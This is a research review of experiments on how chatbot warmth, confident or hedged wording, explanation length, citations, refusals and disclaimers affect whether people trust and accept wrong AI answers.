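A friendly wrong answer does less damage if people check it. Yazan and colleagues recorded checking with a browser extension that logged which pages participants visited, instead of relying on their memory. Checking was mostly habitual. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Only 13% visited no websites, used no other AI system and sent the chatbot no further messages.

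Warmth did not detectably change any of these behaviours, but the estimates were imprecise, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. By contrast, in the weight-guessing experiment by Sah and colleagues, a confident adviser made people less likely to seek feedback.

People were also about as likely to look up a right answer as a wrong one, with no detectable difference, so they were not deciding when to check by sensing that an answer was wrong. However, in their written comments, 115 participants described checking under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong to them. Participants were more likely to visit ordinary websites if they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but that judgement was a poor guide because it led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

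Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether people checked elsewhere. People with more trust were much less likely to visit ordinary websites and somewhat less likely to consult another AI system. They were more likely to send further messages to the same chatbot, which is a weak check if the chatbot is wrong. The link may partly reflect people losing trust in chatbots because of what they found elsewhere.

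Checking did not reliably help, as people who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues blame this partly on anchoring, because people had already seen the chatbot's answer and may have stopped at the first page that agreed with it. Pages that agreed with the wrong answers were also easy to find, because the researchers chose topics on which sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common errors in search results. For example, Wikipedia's list of megadiverse countries put Venezuela above Colombia for plant species.

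People who consulted other AI systems were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues recommend doing so. But individuals were no more accurate on questions where they consulted AI systems more than usual, so the people who consult other systems may be more accurate anyway. Participants with higher chatbot literacy, meaning those who said they were more familiar with AI terms, also did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they were not detectably more likely to check. They may have been better at judging what they found.

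These habits may not be typical. The participants had agreed to install tracking software, and many others dropped out when they learned it was required. A button beside the chatbot opened a web search for the question, which probably encouraged people to check the chatbot's answers, and a small bonus for each right answer gave them a reason to do so.

### Warmth compared with competence

How much warmth affects trust may depend on how competent the chatbot seems. Kadambi and colleagues varied both warmth and competence in their experiment, and competence raised trust far more. The 58 participants in this part of the study chatted about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. They had two exchanges with each of nine versions of the chatbot, one for every combination of low, medium and high warmth and competence.

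Participants rated the warmest chatbot versions 2.8 points warmer than the coldest on a seven-point scale, but trusted them only 0.6 points more. Almost all of that gain in trust came between low and medium warmth, with no detectable gain from medium to high. So a chatbot may lose some trust by being unfriendly, but it gains little by going from pleasant to effusive. Participants also rated warmer versions 0.4 points more competent, a small halo effect.

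The much larger effect of competence is harder to interpret. The instructions described competence as intelligence, efficiency, skilfulness and confidence, and a model told to show little of it can omit things or make mistakes as well as sound unsure. Participants rated the least competent versions three points less useful and much more frustrating than the most competent. Manner alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap in usefulness. Nobody measured whether the answers were correct, so people may have trusted the competent versions more because those versions were correct more often.

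The other 57 participants interacted with chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy, which means understanding what someone thinks or wants, raised trust by about half a point. Affective empathy, which means seeming to share someone's feelings, had no detectable effect on trust, though it made the chatbot seem more human. This suggests that being understood affects users' trust in an answer more than being comforted does. But a chatbot that understands what the user wants will also tend to give a more relevant answer, and participants did find the versions with cognitive empathy more useful, so better content may explain some of the added trust.

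*How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, a student thesis by Su at the University of Washington, compared two ways of giving the same advice. The 227 participants read a conversation in which a woman asked a chatbot about either a security alert or wearing a mask on the bus. The chatbot either acknowledged her worries (the supportive style) or set out the steps without sympathy (the precise style). The supportive style made the chatbot seem more caring, but the precise style did little to make it seem more competent.

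In Su's experiment, the best predictor of whether people would follow advice from Anna's chatbot was whether they thought it was competent and reliable. Feeling that it cared predicted this only when the stakes were low. The experiment does not establish that people stop being swayed by sympathy when a decision matters. Su did not assign people to feel more or less trust, so the link between trust and following advice is a correlation. Anna was also a student in the low-stakes stories and in her sixties or seventies in the high-stakes ones, so her age may have affected the answers. None of the advice was wrong, so the experiment did not test whether people would accept wrong advice.

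Two other studies that Yazan and colleagues review are also hard to classify. Takayanagi and colleagues found that people put more trust in an AI financial adviser with an extroverted personality, even though its guidance was worse. Xiao and colleagues found that warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, but did make using it seem less risky. The first study is closer to the worry that friendly systems mislead people, since people put more trust in the worse advice. But that difference in quality also makes the study less suited to showing the effect of tone alone. Retraining a model to be warmer creates the same problem, since it can change how often the model is right.

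### Why the results conflict

The experiments by Pak and colleagues and by Yazan and colleagues come closest to answering this question. Each presented the same answers in different tones and counted how often people accepted wrong ones. In one, people accepted fewer wrong answers from a polite chatbot, while in the other they accepted more from a warm one. Both results could be right, because the experiments differed in several ways that plausibly matter.

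Courtesy and warmth differ most obviously in tone. "With respect" keeps a reader at a distance, while "Amazing question!" followed by emojis is an attempt to be liked. Formal courtesy may make people concentrate without creating any goodwill. If so, studies of "politeness" and studies of "warmth" are about different things, and averaging their results would be a mistake.

The starting point also differed. Students in the quiz already accepted 91% of the neutral chatbot's true answers and 83% of its false ones, so a friendlier tone could raise acceptance only a little but could lower it a lot. People in the other experiment had the web open and could easily find a competing answer. A friendlier tone can influence people more when they are undecided.

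Feedback may also have mattered. Students in the quiz saw the chatbot fail about one time in three and learned of each failure immediately. Yazan and colleagues describe no such feedback. A pleasant tone could make people more likely to agree with a source when they don't know how reliable it is, but have no influence or even irritate them once they have seen the source make mistakes. Neither experiment tested this, but it would fit the earlier research on confident witnesses.

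Tone also seems to have less effect when the comparison condition is already agreeable. Parasuraman and Miller compared politeness with rudeness and found a large difference. In Kadambi and colleagues' data, the gain in trust came almost entirely from removing coldness. Yazan and colleagues' neutral chatbot already seemed fairly warm. Adding warmth to such a chatbot should have only a small effect, and an experiment may need many more than 200 people to detect it.

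Finally, the studies measured different outcomes, and trust ratings did not match what people did. In the quiz, students' average trust in the two chatbots was about the same, yet they accepted 83% of the false answers from one and 67% from the other. The ratings alone would have suggested that politeness made no difference. Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth raised trust slightly, by half a point on a rating scale, but that increase could go with people accepting more wrong answers, fewer, or the same number.

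## Do confident wording and a professional look raise trust in wrong answers?

An answer can look expert because it contains no hedges, gives a long explanation or cites sources. Unlike emojis, these features could help readers judge the answer, because a hedge can indicate that it may be unreliable and a link can lead them to the evidence.

Many of the most detailed experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, which made many more mistakes than current ones, so the error rates in those experiments are out of date. Readers' reactions to a phrase such as "I'm not sure" have probably changed less, and experiments from 2026 have found some of the same patterns.

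### What readers can tell from an ordinary answer

When a language model picks an option in a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability it gave that option, which they call the model's confidence. Users see only the model's text, which may sound as sure at 46% confidence as at 95%.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's confidence with the reader's. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, each with the model's default explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some people got multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and others got trivia. The researchers chose questions to cover the full range of the models' confidence, so the models were right on only 50 to 63% of them.

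To measure calibration, the researchers grouped answers into bands by confidence, and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share right|

For example, if a reader gave every answer a 90% chance of being right and 55% were right, the error would be 35 percentage points. Readers had a much larger error than the models did. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

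The researchers also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while readers' confidence scored 59% or 60%. The models' probabilities were a fair guide to which answers were likely to be wrong, but readers got very little of that information from the explanations.

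Wording still gives readers little help in spotting wrong answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge, and that the certainty of the wording scored only 56% on the same kind of measure.

### Sounding more or less sure

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had three models explain their answers while saying they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual confidence. The 179 participants judged answers more likely to be right with each step up in stated certainty. This was true for all three models and both kinds of question.

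Making the answers sound unsure also changed some of their content. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the model correctly answered that they have the same velocity. One "not sure" version added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. So people may have lost confidence in some answers because the arguments got worse, as well as because the wording sounded doubtful.

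Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, avoided this problem by varying only the first few words of the answers. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. 114 of the participants worked without AI, and the rest saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four of them right and four wrong. For one group, every answer opened with a plain "Yes" or "No". For the other two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge instead. One of these groups saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers added hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right.

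People agreed with the AI on 80.9% of questions when it never hedged and 74.8% when it used first-person hedges. They also answered more questions correctly with first-person hedges, 72.8% compared with 63.9%. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by amounts that chance could explain. People without AI did best, at 74.2%, which is not surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

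The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong AI answers. These rates come from the accuracy figures Kim and colleagues reported. The questions were yes-or-no, so anyone who answered incorrectly after seeing a wrong AI answer must have agreed with the AI.

| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges in any answer | 88.5% | 67.0% |
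| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

In both groups, a hedge made people less likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The drop was bigger for wrong answers, but acceptance of right answers was so high to begin with that this doesn't mean people got better at telling them apart. A standard measure of sensitivity, d′, allows for this by converting both rates to a common scale before taking the difference. Calculated from the group averages in the table, d′ is 1.26 without a hedge and 1.29 with one in the first-person group, and 1.18 without and 0.91 with one in the impersonal group. So a hedge on a particular answer mostly changed how willing people were to accept it (response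 bias), as expected of a warning placed at random.

The first-person group seems to have judged answers better overall, since even among answers without a hedge, it accepted fewer wrong ones than the group that saw no hedges. Perhaps an AI that sometimes admitted doubt made people more careful about all its answers. They reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. But the groups as a whole did not differ detectably in how often they used other sources. The analysis was also exploratory and included only four wrong answers, so the difference in how many wrong answers the groups accepted could easily be smaller than it looks.

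### The cost of hedging right answers

Hedges did more good than harm in that experiment partly because the AI was wrong so often. An impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, adding impersonal hedges at random would lower people's overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 74%. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would make its users less accurate by hedging at random.

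A more recent experiment, described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), also found a drawback to hedging. In it, 210 people judged an AI's responses in a puzzle game where the AI had to place the piece its partner described. Hedged messages lowered how confident the AI seemed from 85.5 to 58.5 out of 100, and acceptance of its correct moves from 79% to 74%. But people also became better at telling correct moves from incorrect ones. The AI placed only 36% of pieces correctly in these puzzles, so people had a lot to gain from doubting it.

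In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the AI, lowering their ratings from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness, and neither kind changed how able or honest people thought the AI was. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of people who saw first-person hedges cited its own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges, who more often cited a hard question or conflicting information. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot may therefore prefer impersonal hedges, even though first-person hedges seem to have improved accuracy more.

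### Confidence in flawed reasoning

A chatbot can also sound more certain than usual. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this on moral judgements in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each of 800 people saw one image, a description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. The researchers put an error into some of the explanations and left the others intact. They changed only the words that signal certainty, using "might" or "seems" in the hedged version, "likely" in the neutral one and "definitely" or "without doubt" in the confident one.

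| Tone | Reported an error in the reasoning | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident, but they did not agree with it or trust it more. Park and colleagues conclude that confident tones suppress scrutiny. However, the percentages in the table seem to include people who saw flawless reasoning, because they average about 46%, whereas about 58% of people who saw flawed reasoning reported an error. If so, a confident tone may have reduced both false alarms and correct reports, which would mean that people were less ready to report errors but not necessarily worse at spotting real ones.

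As in the quiz with the polite chatbot, the trust ratings did not reflect the change in behaviour. Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, found that wording had a large effect on confidence, most likely because they used professional exam questions. Most people can't answer those, so they have little besides how the answer sounds to judge it by. Park and colleagues asked whether someone had behaved badly, which most people have views about, and trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82).

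None of these experiments found that people distrusted an AI for sounding too sure. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment complained instead that the AI sounded too unsure, and one called it "very non-committal" and hard to trust for that reason. Confidence made human witnesses and advisers less credible only after people learned they were wrong, and someone who reads a single AI answer usually doesn't find out whether it is wrong. A user who has caught the same chatbot in several confident mistakes may well react differently.

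### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If wording affects belief this much, developers could make it reflect the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested a simple rule in which the answer includes "not sure" if the model's confidence is below a first threshold, "somewhat sure" if it is between the first and a higher second threshold, and "sure" if it is above the second.

The researchers tested this rule only by reanalysing the second experiment, in which the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence. They kept only the judgements where a participant happened to have seen the wording that the rule would have chosen. In this subset, participants' confidence matched the models' accuracy much better than in the first experiment, and also separated right answers from wrong ones better. The evidence for better separation was very strong for two of the models and moderate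 for the third. The benefit might be larger in everyday use, since people could learn that a chatbot following this rule is more likely to be wrong when it says "not sure".

But matched wording did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because knowing that one option is doubtful doesn't show which of the other three is correct. After judging each model answer, participants chose an option themselves, and they chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. Across both experiments, they were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5, which scored 52%, and 45% with PaLM 2, which scored 47%. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, on questions where the model was right 39% of the time.

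Doubting wrong answers helped people more in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where they could search the web and each question had only two possible answers. If they rejected a wrong "Yes", they were left with the right answer. Most questions that people ask chatbots have more than two possible answers, so users who doubt an answer need some way to find a better one.

The rule also works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its errors. In an exploratory test with 42 people, reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, the AI hedged when a measure of its own uncertainty passed a threshold. Acceptance of correct moves fell to 60%, and people did not get better at telling correct moves from incorrect ones, although they had with the other hedged messages.

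### Marking the doubtful parts

Another approach is to keep the wording and mark the doubtful passages. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this in 2024 with 4,927 American adults. Everyone read the same nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on topics such as gun control and vaccines, but the presentation varied by group. In one group, orange highlighting marked statements that other web pages seemed to contradict, and some answers also had green highlighting on statements that other pages supported.

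Colour highlighting that showed the AI's confidence reduced trust by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.18. Li and Aral conclude that showing an AI's confidence reduces trust whether that confidence is high or low, but their figures suggest that people responded to what the colours meant. Trust was 0.34 points lower when an answer had only orange marks than when it had both green and orange. If about half of the answers were of each kind, nearly all of the loss came from the orange-only answers, and trust in answers with both colours was about the same as without highlighting.

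Marking uncertainty can also make people more likely to accept an AI's answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which the AI showed uncertainty at different levels of detail. When it marked uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words), people agreed with it more but did not get better at detecting its errors. When it marked uncertainty on the relations described in an answer, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They may have taken the marks as a sign that someone had already checked the answer. If so, an unmarked error in a carefully marked answer could be harder to catch than one in an answer without marks.

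### Length

Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations as well as their certainty in the same experiment. Long explanations had a median of about 64, 95 or 115 words, depending on the model, while short ones typically had 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and contained only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence.

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. They did not get better at judging which answers were right. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, on a measure where guessing gives 50%, and the statistical test favoured no difference.

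Long explanations made right and wrong answers alike seem more likely to be true without improving readers' accuracy, which is a change in response bias. The effect is not purely one of appearance, because long explanations contain more arguments as well as more words, but the extra arguments do not seem to have helped readers judge the answers.

### Wrong answers with convincing explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examined how people use explanations when making decisions. Eighty people each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players write statements meant to fool others, such as one about how many spacecraft have visited Neptune. Some participants saw only the claim, some saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and some saw a ChatGPT explanation of why the claim was true or false. ChatGPT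 was given the same paragraphs and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

The explanations looked like a good substitute for the paragraphs. People who read them were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for people who read the paragraphs, and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. The averages hid a large difference:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
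|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT explanation | 87% | 35% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than guessing. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they do not seem to have noticed a problem. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the Wikipedia paragraphs, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

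If people kept reacting as they did here, a more accurate model would make explanations look better on average, but people would still follow most of the wrong ones. Explanations would beat the paragraphs whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time, a level current models easily pass on many kinds of question. Users would then be right to prefer explanations as a general policy.

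The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the explanation. Nobody saw a verdict of "true" or "false" without an explanation, so people may have followed the verdict rather than the explanation. Each group also had only 16 people. Si and colleagues also tried having ChatGPT argue both sides and, separately, showing the explanation together with the paragraphs. Both reduced reliance on wrong explanations, but neither made people more accurate than the paragraphs alone did.

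In a study by Park and colleagues, only 39% of people noticed when the AI's reasoning skipped an important step, while 69% noticed when it contradicted itself and 66% noticed when it included an invented detail. When the reasoning had no errors, 15.5% still reported one. Skipped steps were also the most common fault in the reasoning the researchers examined from six models. Omissions are hard to notice, and some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

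People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who saw flawless reasoning did (3.12 compared with 3.23 out of 7), while those who noticed one gave it 1.99. People did withdraw their trust when they found a mistake, so the main difficulty was finding it. (It is also possible that people who already distrusted the system looked harder for errors.)

### Links and citations

Links should make mistakes easier to find because readers can follow them. In Li and Aral's experiment, adding clickable references to an answer slightly raised both trust, by 0.09 points on the seven-point scale, and willingness to share, by 0.12. The increase in trust was statistically significant on only three of the nine topics.

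The researchers also made versions of seven answers with one bad reference, which was a broken link in five cases and a link to an irrelevant page in two. Trust was only 0.02 points lower with a bad reference than with good ones, a difference that chance could explain. Even people who saw a bad reference in the first answer, when they were taking the most time, trusted that answer no less.

This result shows that people give credit for links they have not checked. It does not show that links make people believe false answers, because the text was the same in every version, bad references were not attached to false statements, and no one had to decide whether an answer was true.

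Reference links led people to spend about six seconds longer on each answer and click slightly more often. Other evidence suggests that people overstate how much they use links. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants clicked on a link for about a third of the AI's answers, but for about two thirds they said they had based their decision on reading the linked sources. One participant said they assumed the answer was right if a link's title agreed with the AI.

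Li and Aral also showed one group the same text laid out as an ordinary Google search result, with a note that AI had not written it. Trust was 0.04 points higher than for the AI version, but this difference disappeared in one of their own checks. People were also 0.14 points more willing to share the text, but the layout and the note changed together, so either could have caused the increase.

An answer can also appeal to authority without giving a link, by mentioning "research" or "experts". In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 real exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. The AI's answer used such language in 31.9% of these exchanges and included a written web address in 1.33%. The true gap may be smaller, because saved conversations can lose links that users saw.

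Biswas and Lin found that users generally questioned answers more when they referred to outside authority, both by asking for evidence and by disagreeing outright. Users also questioned hedged answers more, with requests for evidence slightly more common than disagreement. If such language made people less critical, we would expect less questioning. But the wording was not randomly assigned, and chatbots may refer to research more often on contested topics, where users are more likely to argue anyway. The records also show only what people typed next, so a user who checked an answer elsewhere without saying so looks the same as one who believed it.

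## Do refusals and warnings make the other answers look more reliable?

Tone, hedges and links are part of the answer a user is judging, while a refusal comes from a different exchange. Refusing a question about pipe bombs can therefore affect a user's belief in an answer about plants only if the user draws some conclusion about the system as a whole. For example, the user might think that such a careful system would not have answered the plant question unless it knew the answer.

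OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), a document on the model's risks, reports that some of the company's early studies suggested that GPT-4's caution might "inadvertently foster overreliance", because users came to trust the cautious approach. This remark is about hedging, not refusals. The card gives no data, method or citation for the studies, so the remark is a reason to look for the effect but not evidence of its size.

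OpenAI added that GPT-4 did not always state its limits accurately, so users could not always rely on its caution. The company had also trained the model to refuse forbidden requests more firmly and accept safe ones more readily, partly to discourage users from ignoring its refusals.

### What a filter does to the answers that get through

Some refusals should raise trust in the remaining answers. Suppose that a model would answer 70% of questions correctly, and that a filter blocks half of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, the filter blocks 15 of the 30 wrong ones and, on average, 3.5 of the 70 right ones. The chance that an answer is right if it gets through is therefore

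66.5 / (66.5 + 15) = 82%.

The general rule is easiest to write in odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one:

odds after the filter = odds before × (share of right answers let through ÷ share of wrong answers let through)

The odds that an answer is right start at 70 to 30, or 2.33. The filter lets through 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds by 1.9. That gives odds of 4.43, which is again a probability of 82%.

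Now suppose that the filter blocks answers because they could do harm, and that harmful answers are as likely to be right as any others. If it blocks 18.5% of all answers, as many as the error filter did, it lets through 81.5% of the right ones and 81.5% of the wrong ones, so the chance that an answer that gets through is right stays at 70%. Making the harm filter stricter would not change this.

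Both systems refuse nearly one question in five, so a user may not be able to tell whether a system is refusing harmful questions or questions it is likely to get wrong. A user who mistakes the harm filter for an error filter will be 82% confident in answers that are right only 70% of the time.

In practice harm and falsehood overlap a little. A harm filter that also caught some dangerous errors might block 5% of right answers and 8% of wrong ones, which would raise the accuracy of the remaining answers to 70.7%. A filter could also lower accuracy, because correct instructions for making a weapon are more dangerous than incorrect ones. If it blocked 8% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, accuracy would be 69.3%. At rates like these, a user who sees the AI refuse harmful requests should hardly change their trust in its other answers.

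### Warnings on some false headlines

The closest well-established effect comes from research on fake news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied how putting warnings on some headlines affects belief in the others. A headline may lack a warning because fact-checkers found it true or because they never checked it. The researchers worked out that a reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, should believe a headline less if it has a warning and more if it doesn't.

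In their first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw no warnings. Others saw six of the false headlines with the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the rated accuracy of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. Ratings rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without the tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The average rise across all untagged headlines was 0.011, about a third of the drop for tagged ones. Of the participants the researchers asked, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified the untagged headlines.

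The second study asked 1,568 social media users whether they would consider sharing headlines. The warning was now the word "FALSE", stamped in red across the picture on three quarters of the false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on three quarters of the true headlines, which made it clear that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines.

| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
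|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headline, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True headline, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

With "FALSE" stamps alone, people became more willing to share unstamped headlines, including false ones. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed the effect. The share of people who thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines also fell, from 38.3% to 16.0%. This supports the idea that people had taken a missing stamp to mean that a headline was verified.

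Their conclusion was partly sound, because the warnings did filter out errors. In the first study, 12 of the 18 untagged headlines were true, compared with 12 of all 24. A reader who knew this should have raised their estimate of the chance that an untagged headline was true from 50% to 67%, but ratings rose by only about 1% of the scale. Participants were not rating probabilities, and many may not have noticed the tag, but they do not seem to have read too much into its absence.

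False headlines that fact-checkers miss also seem more believable, so warnings that reach only a few false headlines can increase belief in false headlines overall. Based on the figures for false headlines, this would happen if warnings reached fewer than about a fifth of them in the first study, or a third in the second. Those thresholds assume that a missing warning always has the same effect, but Pennycook and colleagues point out that the effect may be smaller if people know that most headlines go unchecked.

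A "FALSE" warning indicates that someone checked whether a claim was true, while a chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a bomb indicates a check for harm. Refusals could have the same effect only if users also mistook the check for harm for a check for truth.

### Labels on some AI images

Research on labels for AI-generated images comes closer to that confusion, because the labels describe where an image came from, which doesn't determine whether the claim beside it is true.

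Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with images made or altered with AI. Participants judged whether the event in each image had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Each label lowered ratings of the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings of unlabelled images were 0.019 higher among participants who had seen labels on other images.

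That gain may mostly reflect greater confidence in real photographs, which would be an improvement, rather than people being misled by the labels. Real photographs gained 0.024 and unlabelled AI images gained 0.011, and only the gain for real photographs was statistically significant. However, the difference between the two gains was too uncertain for Pawelczyk and colleagues to confirm this explanation.

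*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same effect in two larger experiments, with 11,044 participants in total. Labelling some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels also made participants believe the accompanying posts less, even when the posts' claims were true. Some participants seem to have taken a label about an image's origin as a judgement on whether the post was true.

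*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) separated origin from truth more carefully. Each of its 1,354 participants judged 24 posts, six for each combination of image (human-made or AI) and claim (true or false). In one group, every AI image had a label, so the labels were completely accurate about origin but gave no information about whether a claim was true. According to a summary by CISPA, a German research institute for information security, the labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images. But they also made people more likely to trust false posts without a label and to doubt true posts with one.

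This resembles assuming that a filter for harmful content also catches errors. The labels accurately marked AI-generated images, but people took the absence of a label as reassurance that a post's claims were true. The instructions may have encouraged this, since the researchers described the task as finding posts with false claims and then explained that the platform labelled images that might be AI-generated. A participant could reasonably have assumed that the labels were meant to help with the task.

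The findings are mixed. *It Works When It Works* reports two experiments on political images in which labels changed people's beliefs about how an image was made but not about whether its content was true. It found only limited evidence that labelling some images made unlabelled ones seem more human-made. People sometimes read a label about origin as a label about truth, but it is not clear when. In studies that found a benefit for unlabelled items and measured its size, the benefit was small.

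### Warnings on every answer

Unlike a warning on some answers, a standing disclaimer, such as "This system can make mistakes" below the chat window, applies to every answer. No answer looks more reliable for lacking one, and the disclaimer can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. It could still make users more cautious about all answers, which would be a change in response bias.

General warnings can increase caution, at least in the laboratory. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, studied why people find repeated statements more credible than new ones. They conclude that a warning makes people more sceptical when they first read a statement, which weakens the effect of repetition. A chatbot that repeats an error during a conversation might therefore persuade fewer people if they had read a warning at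 the start.

Users may stop noticing a line that never changes. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that people might pay less attention to GPT-4's hedges and refusals over time, though it gave no evidence for this either. A fixed disclaimer seems at least as easy to ignore, because it looks the same whether the user has asked about a film or a drug dose. The headline studies also suggest that visibility matters. Pennycook and colleagues thought that many people had missed or misunderstood the small "disputed" tag, and the large red stamp had a much bigger effect, both on headlines that carried it and on those that didn't. (The second study also asked about sharing instead of accuracy, so the stamp may not explain all of the difference.)

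Disclaimers on only some answers could bring back the implied truth effect. Suppose a chatbot adds "check this with a doctor" to some medical answers but not others. A user could take a missing disclaimer as a sign that an answer is safe to act on. That would be reasonable if the chatbot added disclaimers when it was likely to be wrong, but not if it added them whenever a question named a drug. A missing disclaimer would then show only that the question didn't name one.

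### A direct test with refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether refusals make a chatbot's other answers seem more accurate. They had 599 Americans each read replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and physics. The researchers used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a right and a wrong answer to every question, and varied which one each participant saw.

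One group saw no refusals. Two groups saw two refusals among the 18 replies (11%), and two saw four (22%). At each refusal rate, the system told one group only that it was unable to answer the question. For the other group, it added that it had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. Every group saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers and rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

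| Group | Average rating of right answers | Average rating of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.91 | 3.16 |

Participants in every group rated right answers higher than wrong ones, but refusals made no detectable difference to either rating (F(4,594) = 0.42, p = .791). If refusals had no effect, differences at least this large would appear in about 79% of such experiments.

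Other measures gave a similar result. When the AI sometimes refused, participants did not see it as detectably more confident in its answers, and their overall ratings of the system, which covered qualities such as trustworthiness and competence, did not detectably differ. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people judged systems that withheld uncertain predictions to be as competent and trustworthy as systems that always made a prediction.

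The participants did approve of refusals in principle. On average they agreed that it is more ethical for an AI to refuse than to risk giving false information (4.1 out of 5), and that they felt reassured when an AI admitted its limits (3.7). But they also leaned slightly towards questioning the reliability of AI systems that refuse (3.3). A knowledge refusal can make a system seem both careful and poorly informed, and these impressions may have cancelled out.

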